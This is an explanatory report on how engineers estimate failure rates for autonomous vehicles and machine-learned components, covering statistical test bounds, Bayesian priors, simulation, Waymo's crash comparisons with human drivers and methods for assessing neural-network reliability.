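Estimating the rate itself takes much longer. The relative error of a count of x events is about 1.96 / √x at 95 per cent confidence, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human driving, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

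A developer might instead want to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars really cause 20 per cent fewer deaths, the developer needs about 5 billion miles of driving, or 225 years, for a 50 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. By their formula, an 80 per cent chance requires about 11 billion miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure bound for injuries requires only about 4 million miles. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of the project, has since driven far more. Accepting a lower level of confidence also shortens the test. Car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent for components, and using that level here would cut the 275 million miles for deaths to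 64 million.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the safety of their cars before sale by test-driving alone. Miles accumulate faster after launch. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 500 million miles in a year, but the public would bear the risk while developers gathered the evidence.

### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. In Bayesian inference, they express that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the test record. Littlewood and Strigini first use a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. With this prior, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is again 3 /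 T.

A more optimistic prior can reduce the testing needed, but the prior may then supply almost all of the confidence. In one of their examples, engineers have tested a program for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, they must have given the program a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test raised their confidence by only four percentage points.

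Engineers might base an optimistic prior on the past success of their development method. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. This limits what anyone can infer from compliance with a high level of rigour, especially as few methods have produced ten products with proven failure rates.

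Analysts can rarely specify a full prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments, and their paper *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* examines how to draw cautious conclusions from it. In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts state only the part of the prior they can defend, then calculate with the least favourable prior consistent with that part.

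Suppose analysts are 90 per cent confident, before any driving, that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the US rate. In the least favourable case, the fleet's rate is exactly a tenth of the US rate with 90 per cent probability. Otherwise it is just above the US rate, where an unsafe fleet is most likely to have a clean record by luck. If θ is the initial confidence and b is the US rate, the confidence that the fleet is no worse than b after T miles without a death is at least:

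θe^(−0.1bT) / [θe^(−0.1bT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)]

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 75 million miles, compared with 272 million under the ordinary bound. Analysts who start with 80 per cent confidence need 157 million miles, and those who start with 50 per cent need 297 million, more than if they had ignored the prior.

The saving depends on nobody dying. After a death, the least favourable prior is one that gives the fleet a 90 per cent chance of having a death rate of zero. The death rules out that possibility and leaves only rates worse than the US rate, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the analysts must also justify a minimum death rate for the fleet.

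### Ways to see more failures sooner

The shuttle team could create demands instead of waiting for them. On a test track, a dummy pedestrian could cross every three minutes, so 30,000 demands would take 1,500 hours instead of 150,000. The measured failure rate would apply to the campus only if the dummies presented the same mix of easy and difficult cases as people there.

Butler and Finelli calculate that speeding up tests could make it feasible to test some systems against even their aviation target. If a system received one input a day in service, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure would be 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need longer to process each input and that someone must check every answer. The method does not help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

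Simulation can produce demands faster than a test track can, without endangering anyone. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as an average over the situations a system meets, weighted by how often each occurs. Most situations are harmless, so most simulated runs reveal little about failure.

Importance sampling addresses this by simulating difficult situations more often and then correcting the failure count to match their real frequency. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van on one demand in 1,000, and the shuttle fails to stop in 5 per cent of those cases and in no others. The true probability of failure is one in 20,000. If half of the simulated runs include the child and the van, 4,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. Such cases are 500 times as common in the simulation as on the campus,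 so the team divides the failures by 500, which gives 0.2 failures in 4,000 runs, or one in 20,000.

The estimate depends on knowing how common the situation is. If children step out on one demand in 100, the estimate is ten times too low. The team must also have thought of the situation and simulated it accurately. He and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can make a system look safer than it is. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) describe faithful simulation as a challenge in itself and the number of possible driving situations as virtually infinite.

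The team can learn more from real driving by counting near misses. If the shuttle stops within half a metre of a pedestrian 100 times as often as it hits one, the team can measure the near-miss rate with a hundredth of the driving needed to measure the collision rate, then divide by 100 to estimate collisions. But it can learn that ratio only from vehicles that have had collisions, and it must assume that the same ratio applies to its own shuttle.

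The choice of surrogate event matters too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera system that misses a vehicle in one frame because of glare, an error the tracking software will very likely correct. The number of missed frames could therefore change a lot while the number of collisions stayed the same.

Extreme value methods also use the size of each near miss. Analysts fit a curve to the smallest gaps between the shuttle and pedestrians, and extend it to a gap of zero. Suppose the gap falls below one metre once in 100 hours and below half a metre once in 1,000 hours. If a gap of zero is ten times rarer still, the shuttle hits someone once in 10,000 hours.

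This extrapolation assumes that collisions have the same causes as near misses. That is plausible if the shuttle sometimes brakes slightly late, since it will have many near misses before it hits anyone. It is less plausible if the detector mistakes a person in a patterned coat for a hedge, because the shuttle may never brake. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress becomes too high.

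### After a software update

Suppose ten shuttles together complete 150,000 hours without a braking failure and the team then updates the pedestrian detector. The bound of one failure in 50,000 hours applies only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most reliability growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the setbacks from bad ones, although a bad repair can do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by it. They also cite evidence that, in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

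If the team updates the software every month and restarts the count each time, ten shuttles provide only 2,500 hours per version. Even with no failures, the bound for each version is one failure in about 830 hours, 60 times weaker than the claim. If the team instead combines the hours from all versions, it assumes that no update raised the failure rate.

The team could try to estimate the harm. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an update makes braking fail on one demand in 100. This adds 0.0001 to the expected probability of failure on demand, as much as the team's entire estimate for the old version. The team has a stronger case for keeping its braking data when the change is small and separate, such as an update that affects only the passenger display, which runs on its own computer.

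### Where a rate can be estimated

The exposures below are those needed for a 95 per cent bound when no failures occur.

| Case | Exposure needed | Can engineers estimate the rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake relay, two failures per million hours | 1.5 million relay-hours | Yes, by running many relays of the same type under similar use |
| Shuttle braking, one failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | Yes, if the test demands match those on the campus and the software stays the same |
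| Injuries at the reported US rate | 4 million miles | Yes, with a test fleet before launch |
| Deaths at the US rate | 272 million miles | Only with a large fleet, usually after launch |
| Shuttle software that changes every month | 150,000 hours for each version | Not from ten shuttles, unless the team can justify keeping data from earlier versions |
| Flight software, one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No; even the lifetime record of 1,000 aircraft is too short |

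## What have driverless-car crash records been able to measure?

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's driverless-car project, has driven enough miles to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not yet its fatal crashes. The latest version of the comparison, on Waymo's Safety Impact Data Hub web page, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any reported injury.

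### Three crashes behind the 95 per cent

According to the hub's summary, Waymo's cars had 94.82 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. Human drivers would therefore have had about 55 / 0.9482 = 58 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo's figures to December 2025 and those to March 2026 also imply three.

| Data up to | Miles | Serious crashes, Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
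|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77% to 98% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the table use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human figure as known. That figure is based on billions of miles, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's three crashes. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be practically zero. But three crashes are too few to show precisely how much safer the cars are. The true rate could plausibly produce an average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance. Waymo's announcement of 24 September 2026 described the reduction as "20x fewer", but that interval corresponds to anywhere from about 7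 to 94 times fewer.

The reduction grew from 92 to 95 per cent because the table gained 100 million miles and no serious crashes. Part of the increase may come from late police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90 per cent.

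The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Two of the three crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The hub shows a 100 per cent reduction for Atlanta, where human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.9 serious crashes. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate a human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding motorways, and give more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by city, from 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 0.67, which is 90 per cent below the local benchmark but would be only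 66 per cent below Phoenix's.

Both sides of the comparison must also count the same events. A federal order requires Waymo to report any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight, while police records leave out most minor collisions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a total of 797 crashes reported under the order in six months. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. The hub therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

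Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad if the human rate were calculated by dividing crashes by total miles.

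Many injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes, from a national estimate, that 32 per cent go unreported, and raises the human benchmark for injuries of any severity to match. This increases the number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had from about 696 to about 1,024. Waymo's cars had 183, so the correction changes the reduction from 74 per cent to 82 per cent. Some correction is fair because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may differ between cities. It makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

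The September announcement claims more than this method supports. It states that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, assuming that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. But 841 is the middle of a range of estimates for the number of prevented crashes, and more than a third of it comes from the correction for unreported crashes.

Some differences remain uncorrected. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for the hours its cars drive. The reporting rules also change. Waymo (2025) notes that a third amendment to the federal order, which took effect after 16 June 2025, removed the postcode field from the reporting form. The regulator restored the field that September.

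### Which crashes became rarer

In 2025 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison by crash type over 56.7 million miles, as part of Waymo's own research programme. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The hub now uses the same crash types for almost five times the distance. The next table shows the main types for crashes with any reported injury.

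| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but Jang's study suggests that the other driver usually ran into the automated car. The study covers every company that reports to the federal regulator, and it doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit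 them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

A car that brakes abruptly could cause some of the collisions in which it is hit. Jang found no sign of this, though the test was indirect. The automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit.

Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, make up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. This agrees with Waymo's figures for intersections and single vehicles. The result for turning cars is less certain because Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts, and that category can't be checked directly against federal data. The model's classifications also tended to follow the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes where the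 recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

### Insurance claims and an outside study

Liability claims are a second way to compare drivers. They depend partly on who was to blame, and they do not rely on the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of such claims with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote one of Waymo's crash studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the results of the second, which covered 25.3 million miles. Other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injury, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than would be expected for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. With two injury claims where about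 25 would be expected, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction in injury claims is roughly 71 to 99 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that test. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

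That is a reduction of 68 per cent. The institute found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied widely by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute made its own judgements, but it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied and crash reports that Waymo wrote.

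### Careful drivers, empty cars and dashboards

Critics quoted by Infobae object to comparing Waymo with the average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that a lower crash rate may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and that these are only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, emergency braking would prevent about one crash in eight, far short of 82 per cent. The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

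This addresses the point about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers. For that, Waymo would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody records that. The crash records therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers now on those streets, but they can't show whether the cars are safer than a careful driver.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes and in 66 per cent of comparable human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied automated cars, the 28 per cent rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. That 42 per cent concerns how bad a crash is once it has happened, so we cannot simply subtract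 it from Waymo's 82 per cent. Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the benefit, but points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent. This suggests that most of the reduction comes from having fewer crashes.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo, unlike its competitors, lets anyone download its list of crashes and repeat the calculations. But a list of crashes leaves out incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking a street.

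### Deaths and the counting rules

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles to detect a difference. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. That rate includes motorways, so it is only a rough guide for city streets.

Fatal crashes count as "serious injury or worse", whoever caused them and whichever vehicle the victim was in. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo's rules include such a crash because its car was struck in traffic, but would exclude it if the Waymo car had been legally parked. They also exclude a crash in which two drivers swerve around a stopped Waymo car and hit each other without touching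 it, even if the stop contributed to the collision. The human benchmark has the same exclusions, so the two counts are comparable, but neither includes harm that a vehicle causes without contact.

Even a fatal crash that the car could not have prevented raises the distance needed to show a death rate below the national one.

Waymo has tried to learn about deaths sooner through simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not surprising, since the software is designed to obey speed limits and cannot drive drunk, which rules out many of the errors that start fatal crashes. Neither result covers crashes that only an automated car would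 cause.

### School buses

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin had reported about 20 cases since the start of the school year. Nobody was hurt, so none of these cases added to the hub's counts. Through the end of that month, the hub showed 80 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human benchmark, and no serious-injury crashes.

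Both findings can be true. Suppose, using invented odds, that a fleet illegally passes a stopped bus once in 500,000 miles and hits a child on one pass in 1,000. It would injure one child every 500 million miles on average. That would raise Waymo's overall injury rate by about 0.3 per cent, which is too little to notice, and the fleet would more likely than not cover 271 million miles without hitting a child this way.

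The failure is systematic, so engineers can correct it once they know about it. They learned about it from reports of the cars' behaviour, not from a rise in the crash rate. A hazard log can list such a failure separately, with a severity of Catastrophic, before anyone is injured.

### New cities, motorways and smaller fleets

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The hub compares crash rates only on surface streets because Waymo has driven few motorway miles. The comparison covers five areas that get little snow and omits about half of the more than ten cities Waymo serves.

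In a June release, Waymo (2026) argued that its record had stayed consistent while it added airports and more complex areas. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the release that the similar results across cities strengthen the conclusions. This consistency is a reason to expect good results in the next city, but insurers need to know how good those results will be in order to set a price.

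Jang's insurance paper uses a statistical model that combines a city's own crash record with evidence from elsewhere, giving the city's record more weight as its crashes accumulate. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46 for the four cities studied, so more than half of each estimate came from outside the city, even where Waymo had driven for years. Jang also treats each software release as a possible break in the record, whereas the hub combines all releases. Waymo says it combines them because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare.

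One company's crash record is weak evidence of how safe another's cars are. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. That comparison used only about one million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Most companies do not publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, has warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

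A small fleet may never collect enough evidence on serious injuries, even if it publishes everything. Waymo's average benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse, a fleet must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. If the campus shuttles average 15 kilometres per hour, ten of them would cover about 280,000 miles a year and need about 50 years to reach that distance. For injuries of any severity, the same ten shuttles would need less than three years, provided they hurt nobody and the team could find a human benchmark for a campus.

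## Can a machine-learned component be given a failure probability?

Ten campus shuttles would need about 50 years of driving before their record provided much evidence about serious injuries. Their engineers might therefore test the pedestrian detector on its own, by counting its mistakes on thousands of labelled images. Engineers disagree about whether the resulting error rate is a failure probability in the sense that applies to a relay.

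Unlike a relay, a neural network that has stopped learning is a fixed calculation. Pai calls such a network deterministic because it always gives the same output for the same input. If the shuttle's detector misses a man in a grey coat in an image, it will miss him every time it processes that image. Its errors are therefore systematic, like those of any other program. Aviation engineers set numerical objectives for hardware but not for programs.

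### Fixed answers, random inputs

Pai's reply is that the network's answers are fixed, but the images reach it at random. Each possible image x has some probability P(x) of being the next one. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × e(x)

The term e(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

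Suppose the shuttle's camera could produce only four images of a pedestrian. A person in full view accounts for 90 per cent of demands, a person in shadow for 9 per cent, a person half behind a van for 0.9 per cent and a person behind an open umbrella for 0.1 per cent. If the network misses only the person with the umbrella, it fails on one demand in 1,000. This failure rate depends on the weather and on who crosses the road, because nothing inside the network is random.

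A neural network usually gets many different inputs wrong, so engineers can estimate its failure probability from a sample of labelled images before anyone uses the system. By contrast, engineers learned of the flight plan that stopped the British air traffic control program only when the plan arrived.

Machine-learning engineers already estimate a model's failure probability under another name, generalisation error. This is the model's average loss over the inputs it will meet, where "loss" is a penalty for each wrong answer. Pai proves that if a yes-or-no classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its generalisation error equals its failure probability, because the average of these ones and zeros is the proportion of wrong answers. Calculating the exact value would require knowing the probability of every input, so engineers estimate it from test images.

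### From a missed warning to a missed image

Pai uses this result to turn a safety objective into a requirement for a network. His example is the camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. An earlier analysis of the system limited the probability of missed signs to 4 in 10,000 per flight. It halved that figure because an average flight passes two signs, so the objective is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

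At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the system has about 1.2 seconds to detect each sign. The camera must detect the sign within 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop. This leaves 19 metres, in which the network processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, which need not be consecutive.

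The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The probability of missing the sign equals the objective of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which reduces that probability to about 5 in 100,000. The warning could therefore be very reliable even if the network is wrong about one image in ten. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss roughly one image in six, but false alarms would be more likely.

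Engineers then need enough test images to show that the network meets its requirement. Pai uses a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of images, ε is the largest error the engineers will tolerate in their estimate, and δ is the probability of a larger error. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, so n is 26,393 independent images. Halving ε would require four times as many.

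The formula holds for any distribution of inputs, so it requires more images than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce the number to about 6,800 if the true miss rate is 0.1.

The calculation covers only missed signs. Pai assumes that the camera works, that no other object resembles the sign and that no data are corrupted on the way. He leaves false alarms for later work and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

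### Twelve images of one sign

Images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If low sun hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide the sign in the next eleven. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the network misses one image in ten on average, so it meets Pai's limit for a single image.

| How the misses occur | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the objective |
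|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| Glare on one approach in 100, when the network misses 70 per cent of images; about 9 per cent missed otherwise (invented) | 0.0089 | 44 times as high |
| All 12 images fail together | 0.1 | 500 times as high |

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers must use the model only to set requirements, not to verify them. They must verify the requirements, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000, by testing the finished detector on realistic image sequences.

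This is a reasonable defence if engineers do test the whole warning. The limit of 0.1 then gives the people who train the network a target. But Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and he calls the resulting requirements the tolerable worst case. The last two rows of the table show why a test of single images cannot support that claim.

A test of the whole warning need not be much larger. The 26,393 images must be independent, so engineers cannot count 12 images from each approach. If they take one from each, they need 26,393 approaches. By the zero-failure bound, about 34,500 approaches without a miss would show, at the same 99.9 per cent confidence, that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. That is about a third more approaches, and the result would hold however strongly the images within an approach are related.

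### Inputs that the test images leave out

Every estimate of this kind depends on the probabilities of the inputs, which engineers rarely know. He and colleagues point out that the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If ten features of a street scene could each take ten values, there would be ten billion combinations. Some of the probabilities also depend on the vehicle's own behaviour. Students who learn that the shuttle always stops may step out in front of it more often, and the test images would no longer match the demands on the shuttle.

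Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those used for training and testing. It can change a failure probability even if the network stays the same. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in 20,000 in dry weather and 11 in 20,000 in rain. If it rains on 10 per cent of demands, the overall probability is one in 10,000, as the team guessed. In a month when it rains on 40 per cent of demands, the probability rises to one in 4,000.

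Pai proposes describing the operational design domain carefully and stating the period over which the mix of inputs should stay stable. The failure probability then applies only to that domain and period. The shuttle team could quote one figure for summer and another for winter, but it could not foresee a new building that casts a shadow over a crossing.

Rare situations cause a different problem, because a test set can miss them entirely. A situation that appears in one image in 100,000 has a 77 per cent chance of being absent from 26,393 randomly chosen images. If the network always fails in that situation and several others equally rare, their absence hardly affects an estimate of a 10 per cent miss rate, but it matters a great deal for a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

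An overall accuracy score also treats all errors alike. If a person is in the shuttle's path in 2 per cent of images, a detector that never reports anyone is right 98 per cent of the time. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes errors that endanger people from those that only reduce performance. For example, mistaking a red traffic light for green is critical to safety, but mistaking green for red is not. Engineers can estimate a separate probability for each kind of error, as Pai does for missed signs. They still have to decide which misses matter, since missing a pedestrian 60 metres away in one image endangers no one if the detector finds them in the next.

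### Can the network report its own doubts?

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, such as 0.99 for "pedestrian". A score of 0.99 means a 1 per cent chance of error only if the scores are calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99 per cent of the time. The scores of modern neural networks are often not calibrated.

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, replace the network's scores with measured ones. They sort labelled images into groups by score and calculate a confidence interval for the proportion of right answers in each group. If 1,000 of the shuttle's images have scores of about 0.99 and the network is right about 950 of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 93.5 to 96.3 per cent. A cautious engineer would therefore treat these answers as 93.5 per cent reliable. They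 also apply the method to planning, where a network predicts from images whether an action is safe.

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers. Engineers run the trained network on a separate set of labelled images and score how badly its output fits each true label. They then find the score that 99 per cent of these images fall below. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score is below that limit. If the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the list contains the true label at least 99 per cent of the time on average, whatever the design of the network. The shuttle could brake whenever the list includes "pedestrian".

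This guarantee covers all images together. If pedestrians appear in 2 per cent of images, the 1 per cent of lists that are wrong could include those for half of the pedestrian images. The team could avoid this by setting the limit from images of pedestrians alone, but it would then need many more of them.

Pai writes that *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) uses conformal prediction to derive a lower bound on a network's reliability. He contrasts this approach, which starts from a trained network and its data, with his own, which starts from a safety objective. The two could complement each other, since Pai's approach gives the reliability a network needs and the other estimates the reliability it has.

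*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) argues that training-conditional conformal prediction does not provide a valid safety guarantee when used for certification, and that ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion suit the task better. This variant of conformal prediction aims at a guarantee for the particular set of labelled examples that engineers collected, instead of an average over many such sets. With a confidence interval, the shuttle team would count the detector's misses in a fixed number of independent demands and calculate an upper bound on the probability of a miss.

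### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Dong and colleagues estimate the same failure probability as Pai, but they do not rely only on counting errors in a test set. They combine two kinds of evidence: how often each kind of input occurs in use, which software engineers call the operational profile, and how well the network copes with small changes to an input. Their method has four steps:

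1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell, by smoothing the distribution of data already collected.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and record the proportion it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its proportion of errors and add the results.

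The first step relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images of different classes lie at least a minimum distance apart. The third step resembles a robustness test, which checks whether small disturbances change a network's answer. Robustness alone is not enough because, as Dong and colleagues note, a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust.

They first tried the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, the railway technology company. A network had to classify points in a square, and the points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells. They then used two more artificial data sets, one with sparse training data and one with dense.

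| Data set | Error rate on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse training data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense training data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

In each case the estimate is lower than the error rate on the test data, and with sparse training data it is about a tenth of that rate. One likely reason is how the method treats empty cells, which contain no collected data and so have no known label. The researchers assume that the label the network gives most often in such a cell is correct. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records no errors there. They justify this by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which is hardest to believe where there are no data.

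The reported uncertainty is also doubtful. The 97.5 per cent upper bounds lie less than half a per cent above the estimates. These bounds match the paper's formula only if the figures labelled as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens challenge should be about 0.0088 instead of 0.0049.

Photographs have far too many possible cells to test every one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a smaller number of features, estimate the operational profile from those features and test only a sample of cells. They tried this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Each cell took 6.7 seconds for photographs, compared with 0.04 seconds in the Siemens challenge. Dong and colleagues also applied their approach to a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle.

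The method needs seven assumptions. One of the most important is that the collected data represent the operational profile, but the researchers concede that this may not hold in practice. Developers usually collect roughly equal numbers of each class so that the network learns them all. Half of the shuttle's training images might therefore show pedestrians, regardless of how often pedestrians appear on the campus. The team would need a separate record of ordinary driving to set the weights correctly.

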